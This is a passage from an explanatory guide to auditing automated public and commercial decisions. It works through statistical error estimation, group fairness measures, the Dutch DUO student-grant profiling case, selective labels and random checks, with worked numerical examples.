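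The invented agency's reviewers have found 60 wrong refusals in their random sample of 500. Suppose the model flags 70 of the same 500: 54 of the 60 wrong refusals and 16 correct ones. It also flags 2,088 of the other 14,500, or 14.4%. The estimate is then

0.144 + (60 − 70)/500 = 0.124

That is 12.4%, or about 1,860 wrong refusals among the 15,000. The margin of error depends on how much the model's flags vary and how much its differences from the reviewers vary:

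1.96 × √(0.144 × 0.856 / 14,500 + 0.0436 / 500) = 0.019

The 0.0436 is the variance of the differences across the 500 files, 22 of which have a difference. The margin is 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the human sample alone. Without the model, the auditor would have needed roughly 1,100 human-reviewed files to get the same margin.

A bad model can make the estimate worse. *PPI++* (2023) points out that with inaccurate predictions, the original method can give wider intervals than the human answers alone. Its solution is to adjust how much the model counts:

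θ̂ = human rate in the sample + λ × (model's rate in the other files − model's rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, while setting it to 0 means the auditor ignores the model. The auditor can use the data to calculate which value of λ gives the narrowest margin. The table compares the model above with a poor one that flags 30% of refusals.

| | Good model | Poor model |
|---|---|---|
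| Wrong refusals flagged, out of 60 | 54 | 40 |
| Correct refusals flagged, out of 440 | 16 | 110 |
| Margin from the human sample alone | ±2.8 points | ±2.8 points |
| Margin with the original formula | ±1.9 points | ±4.2 points |
| Margin with the best λ | ±1.7 points | ±2.7 points |

The formula corrects the total but not the individual verdicts. If the good model performs as well on the other 14,500 files, about 480 of the 2,088 refusals it flags will be correct, and it will miss about 170 wrong ones. The agency shouldn't reverse a refusal just because the model flagged it, but the flagged files would be a sensible place for staff to look for more errors.

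The 500 files must be a random sample of the refusals, and the auditor should settle the model and its instructions before comparing its verdicts with the human ones. If the auditor keeps rewriting the instructions until the model agrees with the reviewers on those 500 files, the model will look more accurate on them than it is on the rest, and the correction will be unreliable. The auditor can refine the instructions on a separate set of files. If the model has to learn from the reviewed files themselves, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a method that gives narrower confidence intervals than permanently setting some of them aside for training.

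The reviewers should also finish their 500 files before seeing the model's flags. If they copy its mistakes, their judgments will match its flags, and the formula won't correct those mistakes.

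## Comparing outcomes between groups

An agency can have a low error rate overall and still make most of its mistakes about one group of people. To check for this, the auditor calculates the same measure for each group and compares the results. Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions, so the mandate should specify which ones the auditor will use.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

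The simplest comparison uses selection rates. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of hiring audits in New York, gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.8.

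US federal agencies have used the four-fifths rule for employment since 1978. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, they generally regard that as evidence that the practice harms the group. But as Gerchick and colleagues point out, the rule isn't the legal test for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces many workplace civil rights laws, calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

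The four-fifths rule ignores the size of the groups. If a group has only 20 members, each with the same 50% chance of a favorable decision as everyone else, its ratio will still fall below 0.8 about 13% of the time by luck. With 10,000 people in each group, rates of 50% and 45% give a ratio of 0.9, which passes even though chance could hardly explain the gap. The auditor should therefore report a confidence interval as well as the ratio.

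The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If an agency approves 98% of one group and 94% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.96, which is close to parity, but it refuses the second group three times as often.

Groups with similar selection rates can still have different error rates. Suppose an agency approved 82% of disabled applicants for a benefit and 84% of other applicants, a ratio of 0.98. Reviewers then find that 25% of the refusals of disabled applicants were wrong, compared with 12% of the other refusals. The agency therefore wrongly refused 4.5% of disabled applicants (0.18 × 0.25) but only 1.9% of the others (0.16 × 0.12).

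### Equal error rates and equal calibration

An auditor can compare the errors of a risk-prediction system across groups in two main ways. One is to check for equal error rates, meaning that the system wrongly flags the same share of harmless people in each group and misses the same share of those who do cause harm. The other is to check for equal calibration, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same risk in each group. An imperfect system can't achieve both if the underlying risk differs between the groups, even though both seem like basic fairness.

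The COMPAS dispute was mainly about which measure to compare between groups. ProPublica compared false positives, and the developer compared calibration. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) uses a version of the data in which 52.3% of African-American defendants reoffended within two years, compared with 39.1% of white defendants. The table applies a hypothetical tool to 1,000 people from each group. The tool is perfectly calibrated because, in both groups, 65% of the people it labels high risk reoffend, as do 30% of those it labels low risk.

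| | African-American defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 637 | 260 |
| Of these, reoffended | 414 (65%) | 169 (65%) |
| Labelled low risk | 363 | 740 |
| Of these, reoffended | 109 (30%) | 222 (30%) |
| Wrongly labelled high risk, among people who didn't reoffend | 223 of 477 (47%) | 91 of 609 (15%) |
| Wrongly labelled low risk, among people who reoffended | 109 of 523 (21%) | 222 of 391 (57%) |

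Among defendants who wouldn't reoffend, African-Americans are three times as likely as others to get the high-risk label. The tool also fails the four-fifths rule, because it labels 36% of defendants in one group low risk and 74% in the other, a ratio of 0.49. If the developer adjusted the tool until the error rates matched across groups, a high-risk label would mean a different likelihood of reoffending in each group.

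The recorded risk may be distorted. If police arrest one group more readily, that group's recorded reoffending will be too high, and a tool calibrated to the records will overstate the group's real risk.

The right measure depends on who gets hurt by a mistake. For the invented agency, a wrong refusal does the most harm, so the auditor should compare how often eligible applicants in each group are refused. Calibration matters more if staff read the score as a probability and act on it.

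### What New York's hiring audits contain

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of hiring tools to report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports.

For a tool that scores applicants, the law counts everyone above the sample's median as selected, but employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups score above the median, so the ratio of the groups' selection rates under the law is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, made up of 130 people from one group and 70 from the other, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.54.

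Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of the reports used data from real hiring, 16% used test data, and 9% didn't make the source clear. Some of the test data was worthless. One approach was to generate applicants' scores with a random number function, which tends to give every group the same result whatever the tool does.

Even the real data often came from other employers, because the law lets auditors combine data from employers that use the same tool. Readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. Several employers posted reports with identical results for tools from HireVue, a hiring software vendor.

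In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate, while the other 59% showed no clear pattern.

Gerchick and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. That figure and the 53% come from different samples, but both could be true even of the same audits, because each audit contains many ratios. If every ratio had an independent 4% chance of being low, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56% chance of containing at least one low ratio (1 − 0.96²⁰). An auditor should therefore count the comparisons in a report before drawing conclusions from a single low ratio.

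Auditors also calculated the ratios differently. Under the law's definition, no ratio can exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did, generally because the auditor hadn't divided by the highest group's rate. The law lets auditors omit ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This often left out Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. The law requires no figures for disability or age.

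### How far missing group data could move the result

In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. In several, applicants with missing information far outnumbered those with complete information.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected, and *x* applicants have no recorded group. If all *x* belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie between

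s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower figure is the selection rate if the employer rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper figure is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing each by the highest group's rate gives the bounds on the impact ratio.

Suppose an employer selected 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 180 of 400 from group B, and another 200 applicants have no recorded group. B's recorded rate is 45%, so its ratio to A's rate is 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.90. If all 200 belong to B, its rate could be anywhere from 180/600 (30%), if none were selected, to 380/600 (63%), if all were. B's ratio would then be between 0.60 and 1.27. At the top of this range, A's ratio to B would be 0.79. Either group could therefore fall below the four-fifths threshold, even though the reported ratio is 0.90.

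The employer usually knows whom it selected even if it doesn't know their race. If the log shows that it selected 90 of the 200 unknown applicants, the lowest rate for B assumes that B includes the 110 rejected applicants and none of the 90 successful ones. The highest assumes the reverse:

- Lowest: 180 / 510 = 35.3%, a ratio of 0.71
- Highest: 270 / 490 = 55.1%, a ratio of 1.10

This calculation assumes for simplicity that A's rate stays at 50%. But if the 90 successful applicants aren't in B, they may be in A, which would raise A's rate to 590/1,090, or 54%. If all 200 belong to either A or B, the full range is 0.65 to 1.22. An auditor who keeps A's rate fixed should say so, because this narrows the range and makes the result look more certain than it is.

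Gerchick and colleagues used their bounds to show that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8, though they recognise that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. These percentages don't measure how many tools actually disadvantaged someone, but they show that some of the audits could rule out very little.

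### The Dutch student grants

A system can treat groups unequally without any data about them. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used a risk score to check whether students who received a grant for living away from their parents really did so. The score depended on three neutral-looking facts: the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' address. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula:

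risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

The adjustment added points for some older students, depending on how long they had been registered as living away. Without it, a 22-year-old who lived 5 to 10 kilometres from home got 55 points. The factor for the lowest levels of vocational education was 1.2, which gave a score of 66, or "high risk". For a university student the factor was 0.8, so the same age and distance gave a score of 44, or "medium risk". DUO staff then chose students from the list for home visits.

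According to Algorithm Audit, a foundation that DUO hired to investigate, journalists reported in 2023 that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had represented in disputes with DUO had a migration background. The figure covered only students with lawyers, so it was a reason to investigate rather than a measure of the gap. Early investigators had no data on the students' backgrounds, so they used stand-ins for origin, such as surnames. The consultancy PwC concluded that DUO had indirectly discriminated, and DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that PwC also found that the staff's choices had contributed.

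Better data came in May 2024 from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which linked DUO's records to data on where students and their parents were born. It returned only group totals, rounded to the nearest ten. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compares students with a non-European migration background to students of Dutch origin. The table shows the results for 2014.

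| What happened to the student | How often, compared with students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| The algorithm gave a high-risk rating | 2.0 times |
| Staff selected the student for a home visit | 6.2 times |
| Staff selected the student, among those rated high risk | 5.5 times |
| Staff selected the student, among those rated low risk | 1.8 times |
| A home visit found no misuse | 3.0 times |

Much of the gap arose when staff chose whom to visit after the algorithm had run. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. The instructions they followed may have caused the gap, for example by excluding student houses from visits, but Algorithm Audit didn't investigate this.

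The last row also needs care. If the ratios for selection and for visits without a finding both refer to all grant recipients in each group, a visit to a student with a non-European background was only about half as likely to find nothing (3.0 / 6.2). Ministerie van OCW's *Brief Vervolgonderzoek CBS en Algorithm Audit naar controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), a set of briefings for the education minister, lists three possible reasons why misuse findings were concentrated in this group:

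- DUO had checked the group more heavily at earlier stages.
- The outside inspectors were biased during the visits.
- Students in the group really did misuse the grant more often.

DUO had drawn random samples in 2014 and 2017, but they were too small to settle the question. The findings were also unreliable. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reports that DUO sometimes relied on a few conversations with neighbours, and that it lost one in four of the court cases students brought.

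The minister suspended the algorithm in June 2023 and apologised in 2024, and the government announced €61 million in compensation. NL Times' *Government to refund over 10,000 students over discriminatory DUO fraud checks* (2024) reports that the government pledged to repay the students affected. In its annual report for 2024, DUO says it will review all its decisions from these checks, which will take several years.

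### The clustering audit

Holstege and colleagues later tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without any data on origin. They used a clustering algorithm, which sorts people into groups with similar characteristics. It starts with all the students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which the high-risk ratings vary most, stopping when further splits would make the clusters too small. The researchers formed the clusters using 80% of the students and tested the differences between them on the other 20%, because a difference found by searching through data looks stronger in that data than it really is.

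The 214,599 students in the 2014 data fell into three clusters. The statistics office's totals were then used to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European migration background.

| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
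| University students, typically living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |

The 2019 data formed two clusters, with 46% of students rated high-risk in one and 17% in the other. The first cluster again had a higher estimated share of students with a non-European background (36% against 14%).

This finding is less impressive than it looks because the researchers clustered students by the same three facts that determined the score, so it was almost inevitable that some clusters would have high scores. They needed the statistics office's data to show that origin was the issue, and even in the worst cluster, only an estimated 41% of students had a non-European background.

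The clusters would also have understated the gap. Based on the three rows, if origin made no difference to the ratings within each cluster, students with a non-European background would have got a high-risk rating about 1.5 times as often as everyone else. Algorithm Audit's figure was 2.0, although it used a slightly different comparison group.

Holstege and colleagues compared ratings instead of errors because DUO had established the true outcome for only 3,179 students. They also left out 34,050 students whose risk category was unknown. Their clusters cover only the algorithm's ratings, not the staff's choices. They accept that the method can't establish illegal discrimination and recommend using it as a starting point for human experts.

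### Other ways to work without group data

An operator may now be legally allowed to collect sensitive data for bias checks, but it can rarely collect that data from everyone it refused in the past. An auditor of past decisions therefore has four main options.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing groups from names and addresses | Names or addresses, and evidence of how they relate to groups | Wrong guesses blur the difference between groups |
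| Linking records and returning totals | A statistics office that holds the group data | The auditor can't see which individuals belong to the group |
| Clustering | The system's inputs and outputs | The clusters may not match any protected group |
| Changing group-related inputs and re-running | A working copy of the system and a list of those inputs | It misses anything that isn't on the list |

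Names and addresses are usually the quickest way to infer which group people belong to. Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted* (2024) describes how the ministry's first findings in the DUO case used surnames that didn't sound Dutch and neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant origin. But incorrect guesses tend to shrink the measured gap between groups. Suppose a system flags 40% of one group and 20% of another, the groups are the same size, and the auditor assigns 80% of each correctly. The measured rates are then 36% and 24%, a gap of 12 percentage points instead of 20. The ministry's briefings suggest that the real disparity was larger than PwC's results had indicated, which fits this pattern, though the methods also differed in other ways.

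If officials reacted to a foreign-sounding surname, the surname may also explain their choices better than the student's country of birth would. For disability, however, names and addresses are almost useless.

Linking data through a statistics office is usually the best option where it exists, because the office has real group data and needn't reveal anyone's origin to the auditor. The auditor has to request the right breakdown in advance. Algorithm Audit couldn't have calculated that staff selected one group 5.5 times as often within the high-risk category if it had received only the totals for each step. Rounding is harmless for thousands of students but can distort the results for a small group, since a true count of 14 would appear as 10.

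Barach proposes that the auditor take every case in turn, reset group-related inputs, such as sex, race and age, to the values of the favoured group, and run the decision again. If a rejection becomes an acceptance, those inputs determined the outcome.

Barach tested this method on census data, treating an income over $50,000 as success in a job application, and re-ran every case with the group-related inputs reset. Reviewing the 5% of cases whose scores changed most would have found 55% of the applicants rejected because of those inputs, compared with 6% for reviewing 5% of cases chosen by group membership. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because Barach defined these applicants as the ones whose rejections the reset reversed. An auditor who has already re-run every case can list them directly.

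The reset changed 8.0% of decisions, but only 0.9% were rejections that became acceptances. The rest were acceptances that became rejections, which is puzzling if the reset gave everyone the favoured group's values. Barach also trained the tested models himself and had no access to a real employer's system.

Correcting all the changed decisions raised women's impact ratio from 0.08 to 0.45, still far below 0.8. Barach attributes the remaining gap to inputs such as education and working hours, which were themselves related to sex and race. This limit would have been serious for the DUO score, which had no input for origin to reset. If the auditor had put type of education on the list, the 22-year-old vocational student's score would have dropped from 66 to 44 with the university factor. But the auditor would first have needed a reason to suspect that education was a stand-in for origin.

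For the invented agency, the auditor could ask the statistics office to link all 100,000 decisions to an official disability register, then use the re-runs to investigate the step with the largest gap.

### Why a gap isn't enough to prove discrimination

Groups may have different selection rates because their members applied for different things. Suppose an agency approves 60% of claims for one benefit and 90% for another, regardless of the applicant's group. If 800 of 1,000 people in group B claim the first benefit, compared with 200 of 1,000 in group A, and everyone else claims the second, the overall approval rates are 66% for B and 84% for A. The ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.79, although the agency treated both groups alike within each benefit.

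Auditors deal with this by controlling for other factors, which means comparing people who are alike in those respects. In this example, the gap disappears when auditors control for the type of benefit. That control is reasonable if people chose the benefit themselves, but it would hide the problem if the agency's website steered group B towards the benefit that is harder to get.

In the DUO case, an extreme example, the algorithm gave the same score to students with the same education, age, distance and registration history, whatever their origin. If an auditor had controlled for all of those factors, the gap in scores between origin groups would have been zero. This would have shown that the algorithm didn't use origin directly, which was already known, but not that DUO had a good reason to use those factors.

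Holstege and colleagues explain that, under EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. They cite a Spanish pension case about a rule for part-time workers, more than 80% of whom were women. The operator must justify such a rule by showing that it has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary.

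Preventing wrongful grants is a legitimate aim. Whether the means were appropriate depends partly on whether the three facts predicted misuse, which an auditor can test. In written answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the minister said that the statistical link between education and misuse was too weak. Distance, however, was consistently linked to misuse. The data for such tests come mostly from students whom DUO chose to visit, so the auditor also has to allow for unobserved misuse.

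A rule that sends inspectors to one group far more often is hard to defend if random checks would find almost as much misuse, even if the rule predicts misuse well. An auditor can estimate how many extra cases the rule finds and how many innocent people it exposes to a visit. A court or regulator has to decide whether finding those cases justifies those visits.

The Dutch data protection authority ruled against DUO in November 2024. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024), it found no objective justification for the distinctions between students and said that DUO had failed to evaluate how the algorithm worked. The authority's chair argued that any unjustified distinction between people is discrimination, whether or not it concerns origin. Dutch equal treatment law is narrower and, according to the minister's answers to the Tweede Kamer,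 doesn't cover type of education. The government admitted indirect discrimination, but Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) goes further and classifies the profiling as discrimination based on both race and socio-economic status.

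## Estimating errors that nobody observed

DUO knew whether a student had misused the grant mainly when its staff had chosen to visit that student. Many operators have a similar gap in their records, because their decisions determine which outcomes they later learn. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, and a benefits agency rarely discovers fraud in a claim it never investigates. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, where a label is the true outcome of a case.

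*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem using American bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant would come back for the hearing only if the judge releases that person. This makes it hard to tell whether software would decide better than judges. When the software would jail someone whom the judge released, the records show what that person did, but when it would release someone whom the judge jailed, no record shows what that person would have done. Lending audits have the same problem, since lenders see which borrowers default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

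Investigators can still recover some unobserved facts. For example, they may be able to establish whether a claimant had a second job in March. But an applicant who was refused a loan has no repayment history for it, so the auditor can only estimate whether the applicant would have repaid.

Other outcomes are only delayed. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans at the start of each month, and 1% of each batch defaults in each of its first 12 months. The one-year default rate is 12%, but at the end of December only 6.5% of that year's loans have defaulted, because the newer loans have had less time to default. The auditor should choose a follow-up period, such as 12 months, and count only loans at least that old.

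### What appeals reveal

Suppose applicants appealed against 900 of the invented agency's 15,000 automatic refusals and won 400 of the appeals. Reviewers found that 12% of a random sample of refusals were wrong, suggesting about 1,800 wrong refusals in the year. If every successful appeal corrected a wrong refusal, the figures combine as follows:

| | Refusals | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
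| Appealed | 900 | 400 | 44% |
| Not appealed | 14,100 | about 1,400 | about 10% |
| All automatic refusals | 15,000 | about 1,800 | 12% |

The error rate among appealed refusals is therefore almost four times the rate among all refusals, yet appeals corrected only about 22% of the wrong refusals (18% to 29%, allowing for sampling error). An agency that looked only at appeals might wrongly conclude that nearly half its refusals were wrong, or that it had made just 400 errors and had already fixed them.

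Lawyers have studied a similar bias in court cases. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, credit Priest and Klein with recognising that some disputes are more likely to settle than others, so those that reach trial aren't a random sample. If the invented agency conceded its most obvious mistakes before a hearing, its success rate at hearings would improve without any change in how it decided claims.

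Appeals are still useful for checking the reviewers. A random sample of 500 refusals should include about 30 that applicants appealed, about 13 of them successfully. If the reviewers judged several of those 13 refusals correct, the files probably lacked evidence that the applicants supplied later. The true error rate would then be above 12%, and the auditor should contact some of the applicants who never appealed.

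### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

An auditor can learn about refused borrowers if some officials approve more people than others. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applications to each of two loan officers. The lenient officer approves 900, of whom 90 default. The strict officer approves 700, of whom 56 default. The lenient officer made 200 more loans and had 34 more defaults, so about 166 of the extra borrowers repaid. This implies that at least about 166 of the 300 applicants the strict officer refused would have repaid. The lenient officer would also have refused 100 of those 300, and the comparison doesn't show how many of them would have repaid.

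This works only if three things are true:

- The two officers really do get similar applicants.
- They affect repayment only by approving or refusing. If the lenient officer also offers lower interest rates, the comparison fails.
- The lenient officer would approve everyone whom the strict one approves.

*The Selective Labels Problem* uses the same variation to test a model, with a method called contraction. The auditor takes the lenient officer's 900 approved applications and has the model reject the 200 it scores as riskiest. The outcomes of the remaining 700 are all on record. If 42 of them defaulted, the model did better than the strict officer, who had 56 defaults at the same approval rate. Contraction can't test the model at an approval rate above the lenient officer's 90%.

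*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) relied partly on the near-random assignment of bail cases to judges. In one simulation, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures estimate what a policy would do and don't come from a court that adopted it. Judges may also want to prevent outcomes that the algorithm doesn't predict, such as violent crime specifically, although the simulated gains extended to violent crime and came with smaller racial disparities.

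Automation removes much of this evidence. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that inconsistent human decisions are useful for learning because they create something close to an experiment. Software that applies one threshold to everyone removes that inconsistency. But the invented agency raised its threshold from 400 to 420 in June, so applicants who scored 400 to 419 got the benefit before the change and were refused after it. If later checks confirmed that nearly all of the earlier group were eligible, most of the later group probably were too. The change gives no such evidence about applicants who scored 250, because the agency would have refused them under either threshold.

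### Inferring the missing outcomes, or giving a range

When there is no variation between decision-makers, an auditor can assume that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with similar files. If 90% of approved borrowers with a certain income and credit history repaid, the auditor assumes that 90% of refused applicants with the same income and history would have repaid too.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact answers only if approval was unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded facts and every kind of applicant had some chance of approval.

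Human decisions often break the condition about recorded facts. A loan officer may have turned someone down for evasive answers that never went into the file. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded factors makes evaluations misleading. Software that decides only from stored inputs avoids this problem because the auditor can see everything it used, but it leaves people below the threshold with no chance of approval. The auditor then has to extrapolate from people above the threshold, which is reasonable for scores just below it but mostly guesswork for scores far below. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that even with human decision-makers, it is rarely reasonable to assume that everyone had a chance, since people whom every expert would refuse never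 appear among the known outcomes.

A more cautious auditor can give a range. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, limits how far the odds of an outcome can differ between observed and hidden cases with the same recorded facts. If *p* is the default rate among approved borrowers and Γ is the limit, the default rate among similar refused applicants lies between

p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

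With a 10% default rate among approved borrowers, Γ = 2 gives a range of 5.3% to 18.2%, and Γ = 5 gives 2.2% to 35.7%. More data of the same kind won't narrow the range. The auditor can't determine Γ from the data, so they have to justify their choice with outside knowledge and should publish the results for several values.

Recovering some of the hidden outcomes narrows the range. Mansouri tested this on loans with known repayments by hiding some of them and trying to bound a model's largest losses. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty when Mansouri chose the most informative cases, but only 16% when the cases were chosen at random. This comparison understates the value of random selection because Mansouri's method keeps the original range for every case that stays hidden, whereas an auditor can use a random sample to estimate the rest.

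### Checking a random share

Random checks need fewer assumptions than any of these methods. The invented agency's reviewers could find only mistakes visible in the file. Suppose investigators also visit 500 randomly chosen people with automatic approvals and find 5 frauds that could not be detected from the files, such as a job paid in cash.

That rate of 1% implies about 800 such frauds among the 80,000. An exact calculation gives a confidence interval of 0.33% to 2.3%, or about 260 to 1,850 frauds. Adding the 3,800 wrong decisions estimated from the file review brings the agency's estimated total to 4,600, or 4.6% of all decisions. The total would be higher if the investigators missed some frauds. If they catch four in five, the estimate of 800 frauds rises to 1,000.

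Precision is expensive. To measure a 1% rate to within a quarter of a percentage point, the agency would need about 6,100 visits.

### A test on payment fraud

Checks on card payments are relatively cheap, so a fraud team can do thousands of them. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes letting software approve payments only while random checks show that few of the approved payments are fraudulent. Deng used real transactions from public datasets but simulated the checks and the delay before their results arrived.

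On one day in an example from online shopping data, the software could draw on 6,643 completed checks, of which 85 (1.28%) had found fraud. The upper confidence limit was 1.906%, just under the permitted 2%, so the software could approve low-scoring payments. It approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments and left the other 490 to staff. Of the approved payments, 41 (1.48%) turned out to be fraudulent.

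An ordinary 95% upper limit from those checks would have been about 1.5%. Deng's limit is higher because it allows for testing many score thresholds over many days, when a threshold could pass by luck. The observed error rate of 1.48% is consistent with the limit, but a single day is weak evidence that the method works. Across the whole test on this dataset, the error rate exceeded the limit in 6.2% of periods, though some of those will have been due to chance because there were few payments.

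### Why old checks lose value

The checks in Deng's example were 15 days old on average. Meanwhile, fraudsters may have learned which payments get through, or a new kind of customer may have arrived. Deng therefore adds an allowance for change and lets the software approve payments only if

upper limit from the checks + L × average age of the checks ≤ permitted error rate

L is the most that the error rate could plausibly rise per day. In the example, L was zero. The group of payments passed the test by only 0.094 percentage points, so it would have failed if L had been above about 0.006 points a day.

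In the shopping data, the software approved or blocked 84.4% of payments without staff when L was zero. That share fell to 71.1% when L was 0.01 points a day, 5.4% at 0.05 points, and 0% at 0.1 points. An operator under pressure to automate therefore has a strong reason to choose a small L, and past checks can't prove that L is too small. Deng shows that unless someone assumes a limit on change, the same records are consistent with none of today's approved payments being fraudulent and with all of them being fraudulent.

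Choosing too small an allowance L can make the method permit automation when the error rate is too high. In a separate simulation, Deng set the true error rate slightly above the permitted one. The method wrongly permitted automation at most 4.1% of the time with the correct allowance, 60.6% of the time with half that allowance, and almost 100% of the time with none.

The invented agency's visits have the same weakness. Five frauds in a year are far too few to show whether fraud became more common partway through. The agency could visit more people each month, or concentrate its visits after a new release.

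*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) describes a related problem in software companies that launch product changes based on good test scores. Once a company stops measuring how those changes affect users, good scores may stop predicting good results without anyone noticing. Schultzberg recommends continuing to run full experiments on a random share of the changes.

### Objections to checking and approving at random

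Random checks take up staff time that automation was supposed to save. On the day in Deng's example, 308 of the 798 reviews were random checks of payments that the software would otherwise have approved alone. But checking too little also creates work, because the software is then allowed to approve fewer payments. Staff reviewed 27.0% of payments at a checking rate of 5%, 23.2% at 10%, and 37.6% at 30%. A home visit costs much more than a payment review, so the best rate for a benefits agency would be different.

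The number of checks needed also depends on their purpose. A few hundred can give a rough error rate, but catching the errors takes many more. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses random checking as a baseline for keeping uncaught errors below a set limit. With random checking, the operator would have to check 95% of decisions to meet a limit of 5%.

Another objection is that random checks bother innocent people. Of the 500 people whom the invented agency visited, 495 had no hidden fraud. The agency can reduce the burden by checking documents and tax records first, telling people that it chose them by lottery, and continuing to pay them during the check. A lottery at least spreads the burden evenly, unlike DUO's visits. The agency can also use the results to see whether its targeted visits find more fraud than random ones do.

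Random approvals are harder to defend because, to learn about refused borrowers directly, a lender has to approve some people it expects to default. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) treats these approvals as an investment. Slides on this work (IBM Research, 2021) value an approval at 1 − *c* if the borrower repays and −*c* if the borrower defaults, and a refusal at 0. With *c* = 0.8, a lender that approves 100 people who each have a 70% chance of repaying can expect to lose 10 units (70 × 0.2 − 30 × 0.8 = −10). The loss is worthwhile if what the lender learns improves its later decisions by more than 10 units, after discounting more distant gains.

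This calculation leaves out the 30 borrowers who default. A lender could protect them by making the test loans small, not pursuing unpaid ones, and choosing only applicants just below the threshold, though it would then learn nothing about applicants further below it. Another objection is that it's unfair for two people with identical files to get different answers. The usual reply is that applicants already face a lottery when officers differ in strictness, but that is a poor reason to add another one without telling them.

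Investigators can check an applicant's eligibility for benefits after a refusal, so a benefits agency normally doesn't need random approvals. It can pick refused applicants at random, help them gather evidence, and pay those who turn out to qualify. Random approvals may also be unlawful if they involve paying people who fail the statutory conditions.

Releasing bail defendants at random could endanger other people. D'Amour (2025) observes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the high stakes that make careful evaluation essential also make it harder. Comparing lenient and strict judges is probably the best an auditor can do in bail cases, though it provides no evidence about defendants whom every judge would jail.

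## From findings to corrected decisions and changed systems

The invented agency's auditor estimates that about 1,800 of the year's 15,000 automatic refusals were wrong. To get the people affected paid, the auditor still has to work out why the refusals went wrong and which other cases share the fault, then get someone at the agency to correct the decisions by a set date.

### Writing a finding

Suppose 45 of the 60 wrong refusals in the sample happened because the system took the applicant's income from an old tax file, although the applicant was earning less by the time of the claim. The auditor might write this up as follows.

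| Part of the finding | What the auditor writes |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The law bases entitlement on income in the month of the claim |
| Evidence | 45 of 500 randomly chosen automatic refusals relied on an income figure over three months old, and payslips put the applicant under the limit (case numbers attached) |
| Extent | About 1,350 of the year's 15,000 automatic refusals, with a 95% interval of about 970 to 1,730 |
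| Cause | The software uses the newest tax file it has, however old that is |
| Consequence | Eligible people went without the benefit, and most of them didn't appeal |
| Required action | Stop refusing claims automatically on old income data, then reopen the refusals that relied on it |
| Owner | The agency's head of operations |
| Date | Stop within a week; finish reopening within six months |

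The usual formula for a sample proportion gives the extent. A rate of 45 in 500 is 9%, with a margin of error of plus or minus 2.5 percentage points, which is equivalent to about 376 refusals in 15,000.

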